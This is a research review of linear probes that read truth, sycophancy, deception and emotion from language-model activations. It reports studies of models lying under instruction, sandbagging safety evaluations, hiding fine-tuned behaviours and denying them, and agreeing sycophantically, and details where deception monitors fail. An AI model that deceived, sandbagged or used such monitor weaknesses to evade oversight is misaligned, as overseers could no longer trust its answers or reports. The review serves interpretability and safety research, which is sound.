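In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained and tested on the same kind of data all had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. One probe trained on all the kinds of data did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single kind.

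Frodo is fictional, so a direction that groups the claim about what he carried with the boiling point of water can't be tracking facts about the real world alone. Agreement with the training texts would explain this transfer to fiction better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest how such a direction might arise. They trained a one-layer model on data where true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. In such data, recognising that one statement is false helps to predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false linearly. Statements that are true within a story also tend to appear together, so the same mechanism could apply to them.

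The score of 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying is harder to interpret. The labels in this dataset are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked whether a statement suits the prompt would score near 1. The probes evidently did neither consistently. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so it had learned a fair amount about literal truth.

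Both sets of labels are also open to dispute. A model that follows an instruction to play a dishonest person isn't lying in the usual sense, and neither is one that breaks character to say something true. In the sycophancy dataset, an expert's opinion is a legitimate reason to change an answer, so the user may have persuaded the model in some of the cases labeled as lies. The model switched less often when it was more confident in its original answer, which is consistent with persuasion but could also result from social pressure. Ying and colleagues restricted the dataset to answers the model had originally given with a probability above 0.5, and got similar results when they used originally correct answers instead. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the model now treats the expert's answer as correct, a truth probe that doesn't flag it is working properly.

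### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

A cosine similarity near zero between two truth directions doesn't reliably show that the model represents truth separately in each domain, though researchers often interpret it that way. Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero between their probes for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. For instance, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

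The activations in this model have 8,192 dimensions but vary substantially along fewer than 200 of them. A probe can have large weights on the other dimensions, which change its angle a great deal but hardly affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

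Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated components, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, so they rank most examples in a similar order.

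Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open, but much of the fit seems to follow from the definition. A probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, so its scores closely track the labels. Another probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores must track the labels too. If a probe's scores form bell curves of equal width in two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.5 with the labels corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

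For the same reason, the measure isn't much use for predicting transfer. Calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the target domain, and anyone with those labels can test transfer directly. The measure is useful for showing that near-perpendicular probes are weak evidence for separate notions of truth. That includes the perpendicular directions Poulis and colleagues found with and without a question, although their transfer tests also showed a real loss.

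### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality. Some work across all domains, others in only one, and the rest fall in between. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, and tested it by extending INLP, the repeated training and removal of probes that Rocchetti and Ferrara used for refusal. The extended version, Stratified INLP, has two stages:

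1. Apply INLP to all domains together, which gives several perpendicular general directions, and then to smaller groups of domains, to remove directions that only those domains share.
2. Train probes on one domain at a time, using what is left. These give the directions specific to that domain.

The first stage produced five directions that worked well across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a scenario about insider trading. The second-stage directions were accurate in their own domains but mostly close to chance elsewhere.

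The specific directions are good evidence that a domain can contain information about truth that others don't share. The general directions are weaker evidence of a shared representation, because a probe trained on several domains can work without one. Suppose activations for true and false statements are near (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one domain, and near (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. A probe for either domain is useless on the other, yet the direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly. Finding five general directions doesn't rule this out, since each domain may have several specific directions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

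A more informative test is to leave one domain out of training and evaluate the probe on it. Probes transfer among the five kinds of truth in this test, so the five clearly have something in common. Sycophantic lying has much less in common with them.

A second erasure experiment supports partial sharing. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time and retrained probes on the others. The retrained probes stayed accurate in their own domains but transferred only to some of the domains they had transferred to before, and the pattern depended on which kind had been erased. Erasing one kind should have destroyed the rest if all five kinds relied on a single direction, and there would have been no transfer to lose if each had only its own directions.

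Part of the overlap may come from how the researchers made the datasets. They had Gemini write some of the false claims by adding "not" to true ones, so "not" is a clue to falsehood in four of the five datasets. They also made false claims in other ways, such as changing a quantity or a name, which limits the problem. They acknowledge that model-written data can contain misleading clues.

### Do the general directions affect answers?

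To see whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,000 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering toward truth along the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, because it made both answers more likely but increased the likelihood of the wrong one more.

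Both effects are tiny. A change of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and a change of −0.07 makes it about 7% less likely. Steering mainly strengthened the model's existing preferences for correct answers. The test also favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets and its questions were factual. The general direction had sycophancy mixed in, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

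The directions also came from trained probes, which tend to steer less well than the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means directions had much larger effects, although the model's task there was to label a statement in the prompt as true or false rather than to recall an answer. So this experiment shows that a direction can classify truth in every domain and still fail to make answers more truthful, but it doesn't show that general truth directions never affect a model's output.

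### Truth and sycophancy before and after chat training

The gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods seems to grow when developers train a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

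The evidence for the drop is fairly convincing in the Llama models, but the explanation is speculative. In two Qwen models, the directions moved apart only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights. No experiment reversed the change in the activations to see whether the model became less sycophantic. Even 0.74 is a weak score, so chat training can't be the only reason that truth probes miss sycophancy.

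Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and factual falsehood depend on overlapping mechanisms. In each of twelve open models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed when a user's opinion was wrong rather than right, then ranked them again by how much it changed when a plain statement was false rather than true. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed. Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts also detected false statements, with an AUROC of 0.83–0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth.

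Pandey's transfer scores conflict less with Ying and colleagues' results than they appear to, because the two studies label different things. Pandey's sycophancy label records whether the user is wrong, regardless of how the model answers. A probe trained on it learns to detect a false claim in the prompt, so it should also work on other false claims. Ying and colleagues' label records whether the model abandoned its own answer. Pandey attributes the difference in results to method, arguing that trained probes pick up features specific to each task while the difference of means captures what the tasks share. But Pandey's transfer scores come from logistic regression, which is a trained probe, so method can't be the whole explanation.

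Pandey's experiment with the shared heads is more relevant because it suggests that a small model can process a user's error and still agree, with the same components involved in both. But two tasks can share components without sharing a direction. When Pandey tested agreement on matters of opinion, which have no correct answer, many of the same heads were active but wrote along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

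### When a statement is neither true nor false for a model

All these probes divide statements into true and false, but a model may have no information either way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to this two-way division in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They also object to the common assumptions that labels based on human knowledge match what the model has learned, and that the last token carries all the information about whether a statement is true.

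One study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements about real cities, medicines and word meanings. It added a third class, "neither", made of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

The sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning) probe uses every token in a statement. It first learns which tokens are most informative, favouring those in the part that determines whether the statement is true, such as the country in a claim about a city's location. It then trains three classifiers, one each for true, false and neither, and converts their scores into three probabilities. Finally, conformal prediction gives a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The set can have more than one label when the probe is uncertain.

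sAwMIL transferred between topics better than the other probes did. Difference-of-means probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to abstain. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since those probes had no examples of the third class in training. But the failure matters in practice because people will ask models about things absent from their training data.

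Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not two ends of one axis. They measured the effective rank of the directions for "true" and "false", which is 1 if the directions lie on the same line and 2 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 1.93 for sAwMIL.

Adding a third class can separate the directions for "true" and "false" even if truth lies on one axis, so finding separate directions doesn't show that it lies on more than one. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for neither, and the second is 1 for familiar things and −1 for invented ones. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and those that are neither at (0, −1). Subtracting the average of the other two classes gives (1.5, 1) as the direction for "true" and (−1.5, 1) as the direction for "false". Their cosine is about −0.38 rather than −1, although only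 the first number represents truth. Both directions include familiarity because it helps to exclude the third class.

Galeone and colleagues separated real from invented entities perfectly in Gemma 2 2B, so models represent something like familiarity. The sAwMIL results may therefore show a truth axis plus a familiarity axis, rather than separate axes for truth and falsehood. Invented names may also have unusual spellings, which a probe could detect without measuring what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further checks, and suggest testing with real events that happened after a model's training.

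Steering with sAwMIL's "true" direction changed the probability of correct answers relative to random ones by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the difference of means. Bürger and colleagues' method scored nearly as high, at 0.41, although it was worse at distinguishing the three classes. This measure ignores the sign of the change, so it doesn't show whether steering toward "true" made correct answers more likely.

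### What "a truth direction" can mean

The best-supported claim is that many models have, at a suitable layer, a direction that separates correct from incorrect short statements about familiar subjects. This direction also works on new topics and negated statements, so it captures more than memorised wordings, which is a good result for a concept as abstract as truth. But it can fail when the model, layer, prompt or kind of statement changes.

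It is much less clear that a model has one direction for truth in general. The joint probe can classify every domain in its training data with one set of weights, but it could do this by combining separate directions. The spectrum hypothesis, that truth directions vary in generality, fits the results better than either a single direction or fully separate ones. It is also hard to refute, because it is compatible with almost any pattern of partial transfer. The useful part is the measurements of which domains share directions and how strongly.

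A direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily measure what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would match the labels as well as truth does on most datasets, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Researchers can't easily rule these out, because they can only label statements whose truth is already well established. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own direction has this limitation.

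Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for calling a pattern of activity a representation of truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The directions for simple statements clearly meet the first condition, and Marks and Tegmark's steering results are decent evidence for the second. The third has had little testing, because most datasets contain only statements the model probably gets right. A better test would use false claims that the model consistently treats as true, which should score as true along the direction if it tracks what the model has learned.

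## Can a probe recognise deception it was not trained on?

Probes trained on instructed lies often detect other instructed lies, but many fail on lies that a model tells for other reasons. On some datasets they score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Poor training data explains most of these failures, since probes trained on better examples can usually separate the same lies from honest answers.

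### Belief, assertion and intent

A researcher can label a statement false by checking the facts. To label it a lie, they also need evidence that the model asserted it while believing otherwise, and to label it deception, they need evidence that the model meant to mislead someone.

Smith and colleagues give examples where each kind of evidence is doubtful. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a Secret Service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini assured him that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own posture and voice, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction rather than asserting anything. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it stop claiming to be Qwen, so the prompt may have changed what it believed. When a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon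 asked Gemma 3 27B about viruses, Gemma often gave a wrong answer but then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the project, so it was not really trying to mislead them.

Many researchers avoid the question of intent by studying lies, which they define as statements that contradict what the model says when it has no reason to lie. They get most of their examples by telling models to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the instructions told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Every lie in such data follows an instruction to lie, so a probe may learn to detect the instruction.

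### The 2025 probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each pair of training examples contains the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. In one example, the model is told to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a deceptive one. The statement is written into the model's reply in both cases, so neither example is a lie that the model chose to tell. A logistic regression predicts from the reply's activations which instruction the model received. It excludes the last five tokens, so most of its input comes before the text becomes clearly true or false.

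Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe, which was trained only on simple statements, in more realistic scenarios. In one, a model acting as a stock trader can trade on an inside tip against company policy, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Another tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC still ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 (Jayabahu, *The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026).

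Despite these numbers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that probes were not yet robust enough to serve as a defence on their own, according to Mahadik and Skapars in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). They also warned that small choices, such as which layer to probe, could greatly change how many deceptive responses the probe caught.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a further problem with the threshold. The original paper reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. But the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC figures are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

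### Lies told for other reasons

Kretschmar and colleagues released a broader test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all produced by the four open models under test. Probes trained on instruction pairs were close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

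In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried to improve on this by adding fabrications, omissions and exaggerations to the training data. The table gives the AUROC of their logistic regression probe on four of the datasets, at two depths in Mistral Small 3.1.

| Dataset | What counts as a lie | One-fifth depth | Two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
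| Gender secret | A model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Hazardous choice | The model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it otherwise gets right | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Hazardous knowledge | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An AUROC of 0.14 is so far below chance that the probe's scores must have been related to the label, but with the wrong sign. The difference of means did slightly worse than logistic regression on average, and a probe that could also use products of activation values was no better.

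The choice of layer can matter a lot. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs in Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on denials of hazardous knowledge. Its AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even at layer 40, it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. In Mistral, however, using a later layer didn't help with this dataset.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested probes on lies that come from fine-tuning. They trained 13 models to reason privately about a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. A probe like the 2025 one had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies but 0.75 on these trained ones. Fine-tuning may not explain the drop, because the AUROC was only 0.68 when the researchers instead put one of the secrets, the user's gender, in an ordinary model's prompt. A different probe, which reads the model's answer to "did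 you lie in the last message?", reached 0.90–0.93 on the prompted secret.

### Is deception several different things?

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe can catch every kind of deception because the kinds differ too much. They had Claude write 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, some of them for 16 types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on these pairs and tested the probes on ten datasets.

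The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on a dataset where models lie under social pressure.

The 0.797 figure is too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winning probe using the same data they scored it on. Two checks suggest that some of the gain is real. The best probe on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each type of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance.

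But the types of deception overlap heavily. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave highly correlated scores. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied instructions on their own prompted lies, and median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance. Matching probes to types of deception seems to help somewhat on particular datasets, but mismatches don't explain most of the failures.

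Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements accounted for 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the probes could equally be detecting whether a reply fits the prompt's instructions, because the training label is the instruction itself. In one example, the prompt instructed the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the original probe flagged a truthful answer about faults in the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honesty as deceptive when the model's role requires lying.

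### Restricting the probe to better directions

A second explanation is that the activations contain a direction that works across datasets, but training finds one that works only on the training dataset. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They restricted each probe to a subset of the first 100 principal components of the training activations.

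| Probe | False report about insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, about 15 components chosen with test-scenario labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test scenario, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that training on role-playing can produce a good detector for both scenarios. But a monitor couldn't use this method on an unknown kind of deception, because choosing the components required labelled examples of it. In the second row, a language model chose the components. It saw the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast between them, and rated how widely that contrast should apply. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third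 rows for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and one training dataset.

Mahadik and Skapars looked for general directions by having models play eight deceptive characters, such as a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character, computed the first three principal components of these averages, and trained probes on each response's position along them. In two small Llama models, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, but some did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on.

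Al Zami and colleagues repeated this in Llama 3.3 70B and got the opposite result. When trained on one dataset and tested on others, the three-component probes had an average AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. The plain difference of means between deceptive and honest characters reached 0.832. Adding ten characters who vary in whether they know an answer and whether they admit it raised this to 0.916.

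The larger set of characters also beat ordinary probes in Mistral and Gemma models, but in Qwen it scored 0.453, below the 0.559 of ordinary probes. Training a probe on more varied data can work about as well as using the characters. A probe trained on all the other Llama datasets together scored 0.915 once the researchers left out the hazardous-knowledge dataset, compared with 0.917 for the characters' difference of means.

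### Knowing the answer and playing a part

The character direction also did well on the hazardous-knowledge dataset, with an AUROC of 0.912, but Al Zami and colleagues showed that the wording of the replies explains most of this result. Nearly all the lies in that dataset deny knowing the answer, while most of the honest replies do not. Checking for such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

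They therefore compared only replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The three main character directions scored 0.71–0.72, no better than the best random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions can score well above 0.5 here, probably because the lies and the honest replies follow different questions, and the question affects many parts of the activation.

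The researchers built a second direction to represent knowledge. They had Claude write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question and took the difference of means between the two groups. The table compares this direction with the upper end of the range for random directions, on replies with the same wording.

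| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The Gemma result rests on only 34 lies, and the Qwen margin is narrow. The other two results are decent evidence that playing a deceptive part and knowing the answer produce different signals, which a single deception probe may confuse. They don't establish that the second direction represents knowledge, because answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in topic and form, and a classifier given only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time.

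Combining the two directions didn't produce a dependable detector. With the threshold for each dataset set to flag 1% of its honest answers, the combination caught 38% of lies in Llama, fewer than the 47% caught by the character direction alone.

### When truth and compliance share a label

A probe can also fail because its training labels have two meanings. Jayabahu showed this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the number and a rival the other one.

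| | Secret number is 0 | Secret number is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An ally asks | True answer 0, required answer 0 | True answer 1, required answer 1 |
| A rival asks | True answer 0, required answer 1 | True answer 1, required answer 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true answer and the required answer are the same in every example, so a probe trained to predict compliance would have the same labels and therefore the same weights. More data of this kind can't show which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Bürger and colleagues found a similar problem with negation, where training only on affirmative statements mixed truth with a feature that reversed in negated ones.

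With rivals, the labels for the true answer and the required answer are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of A for the true answer has an AUROC of 1 − A for the required answer. A probe that scores 0.01 for truth therefore scores 0.99 for compliance, and its low truth score is not evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Training on both rows of the table separates the labels and prevents the probe from succeeding by combining the required answer with who is asking. Let r be the required answer, and let k be 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival. A linear probe scores each cell as ar + bk, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the two cells where the true answer is 1 score a and b, and the two where it is 0 score 0 and a + b. Each pair adds up to a + b, so the first two scores can't both be higher than the other two.

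Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true answer on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 on the same conversations. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, but it shows that a probe could still recover the true answer.

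The prompt states the secret number, so the mixed probe may just be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of a Gemma model and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model in that version consistently lied to rivals while answering allies correctly.

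Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained on allies under different prompts were both perfect on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Jayabahu tested several explanations for when a probe reverses, and they failed:

- Training a model to deceive by reward seemed to reverse the probe more than telling it to deceive did. In Llama, the scores were 0.000 and at least 0.985, but the instructed model was also a less reliable liar. In other model families, where both versions behaved alike, both scored 0.000.
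- How often the model deceived rivals did not predict the score across models and training methods.
- The model's confidence in its answers to rivals didn't predict it either.

The instruction pairs behind the 2025 probe have a similar weakness, since their label records the instruction rather than whether the model lied. When both instructions are equally common, the two agree at the rate

½[(1 − d_H) + d_D]

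where d_H and d_D are how often the model lies under the honest and deceptive instructions. If the model always obeys, the rate is 1 and the labels are identical. If it lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the rate is 0.775, so a probe that detected the instruction perfectly would be wrong about lying in more than a fifth of cases.

### Testing published probes for compliance

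von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that published probes do confuse truth with compliance. They collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. In one version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In another, both answers follow the character's prompt. A separate compliance test contains true answers that break a formatting instruction and false answers that obey it. For example, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

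The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs from the 2025 probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
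| Simple facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fall from 0.862 to 0.438 is strong evidence that the probe trained on instruction pairs was mostly responding to the prompt. The last row shows the probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include both right and wrong answers after an instruction to answer wrongly, labelled by whether they are true, so truth and compliance conflict in those examples. Apart from one extra topic, this is the only difference from the training data in the row above.

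The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is expected, because the training examples contain the same conflict. The score of 0.976 is more impressive, since none of the characters appeared in training. But compliance isn't the only confound. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

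These results also depend on how von Klinski and colleagues define a lie. When the model plays a flat-earther, they count its answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. That definition is sensible for protecting users from false claims, but an answer that meets it doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

### Missing information or poor training data?

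If a probe misses one kind of lie, training a new probe on that kind can show whether the activations contain a signal the first probe missed. Natarajan and colleagues did this for their ten datasets and reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of them. Moustafa and colleagues trained new probes on half of each dataset, using activations taken after a follow-up question about deception. On the other half, the probes scored 1.00 for the gender secret and 0.94–0.95 for hazardous knowledge.

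So the failures on those datasets, and on the insider trading and sandbagging scenarios, do not show that the model lacks the relevant information. A new probe can still succeed for the wrong reason, such as recognising topics or denials. The game with allies and rivals is better evidence because the same wording and topic occur whichever answer is true. It supports the narrower conclusion that the model retains the truth when it lies, but does not establish whether the model represents deception as such.

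Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions may be a case of missing information, since even probes trained on that dataset scored only 0.75–0.82 in Mistral and 0.61 in Gemma 2 27B. But the labels are doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct in the Llama data, the check contradicted 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. Errors on that scale would lower even a perfect detector's score.

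The results for models fine-tuned to lie are harder to explain. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well when the gender secret was in the prompt but worse after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could have weakened the signal, moved it to another direction, or trained the model to deny its knowledge automatically. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes for each fine-tuned model, but on prompted lies rather than the lies the model had learned to tell. Their experiment therefore can't distinguish a missing signal from one that the probes weren't trained to detect.

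## Do directions exist for emotions, values and relations?

Emotions provide the best evidence that a difference of means can capture an abstract concept. In one large model, emotion directions activated on descriptions of situations that contained no emotion words, and steering with them changed the model's choices. Replications in smaller models have reproduced the detection results much better than the steering results. Probes for values and abstract nouns also work, but vocabulary may explain much of their success. Relations between words give mixed results, with stable vectors for "antonym" but none for "previous" or "next".

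### How Anthropic extracted emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this gave 1,200 stories per emotion. They then computed each vector in three steps:

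1. Average the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then average over all the stories for that emotion.
2. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
3. Remove the principal components that explain half the variance in a set of emotionally neutral transcripts.

In symbols, the vector for emotion e is

v_e = P(μ_e − μ̄)

where μ_e is the average for that emotion, μ̄ is the average over all emotions, and P is the projection that removes the neutral components. The main findings were the same without the third step.

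The second step compares each emotion with other emotions rather than with neutral text, which changes the angles between the emotion vectors. Suppose that, relative to neutral text, happy stories average (3, 1) and sad stories average (3, −1), where the first number measures emotional writing in general and the second measures pleasantness. The cosine between these vectors is 0.8, although the emotions are opposites. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

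*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model tested. The lowest cosine between happy and sad was 0.32. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, so every vector kept whatever emotional passages have in common, which probably explains the lack of negative cosines. Anthropic's vectors add up to zero by construction, so some pairs must have negative cosines, but the construction doesn't determine which pairs. In Claude, joy and sadness pointed in opposing directions, while fear and anxiety pointed in similar ones.

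The main axis of variation among Claude's emotion vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second axis correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check rather than a discovery, because a simple model of word similarity might produce the same pattern.

### Situations without emotion words

A direction for sadness should respond to sad events as well as to the word "sad". Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning. They measured activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally scored high.

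These messages still contain words that suggest an emotion, such as "eviction" or "grateful". A stricter test changed only a number in the message. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, scores for fear rose as the dose increased from safe to dangerous. In another version, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the larger dose produced a higher score for "terrified", especially at the colon before the reply. The user is cheerful in both cases, so the vector must be responding to what the dose means.

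Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar scores at the emotion word. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had fallen almost to zero.

### Effects on choices, blackmail and cheating

Next, the researchers tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They listed 64 activities, from helping people to defrauding them, and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders. From its choices they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as is done for chess players. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with its description's score on the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with its score on the "hostile" vector.

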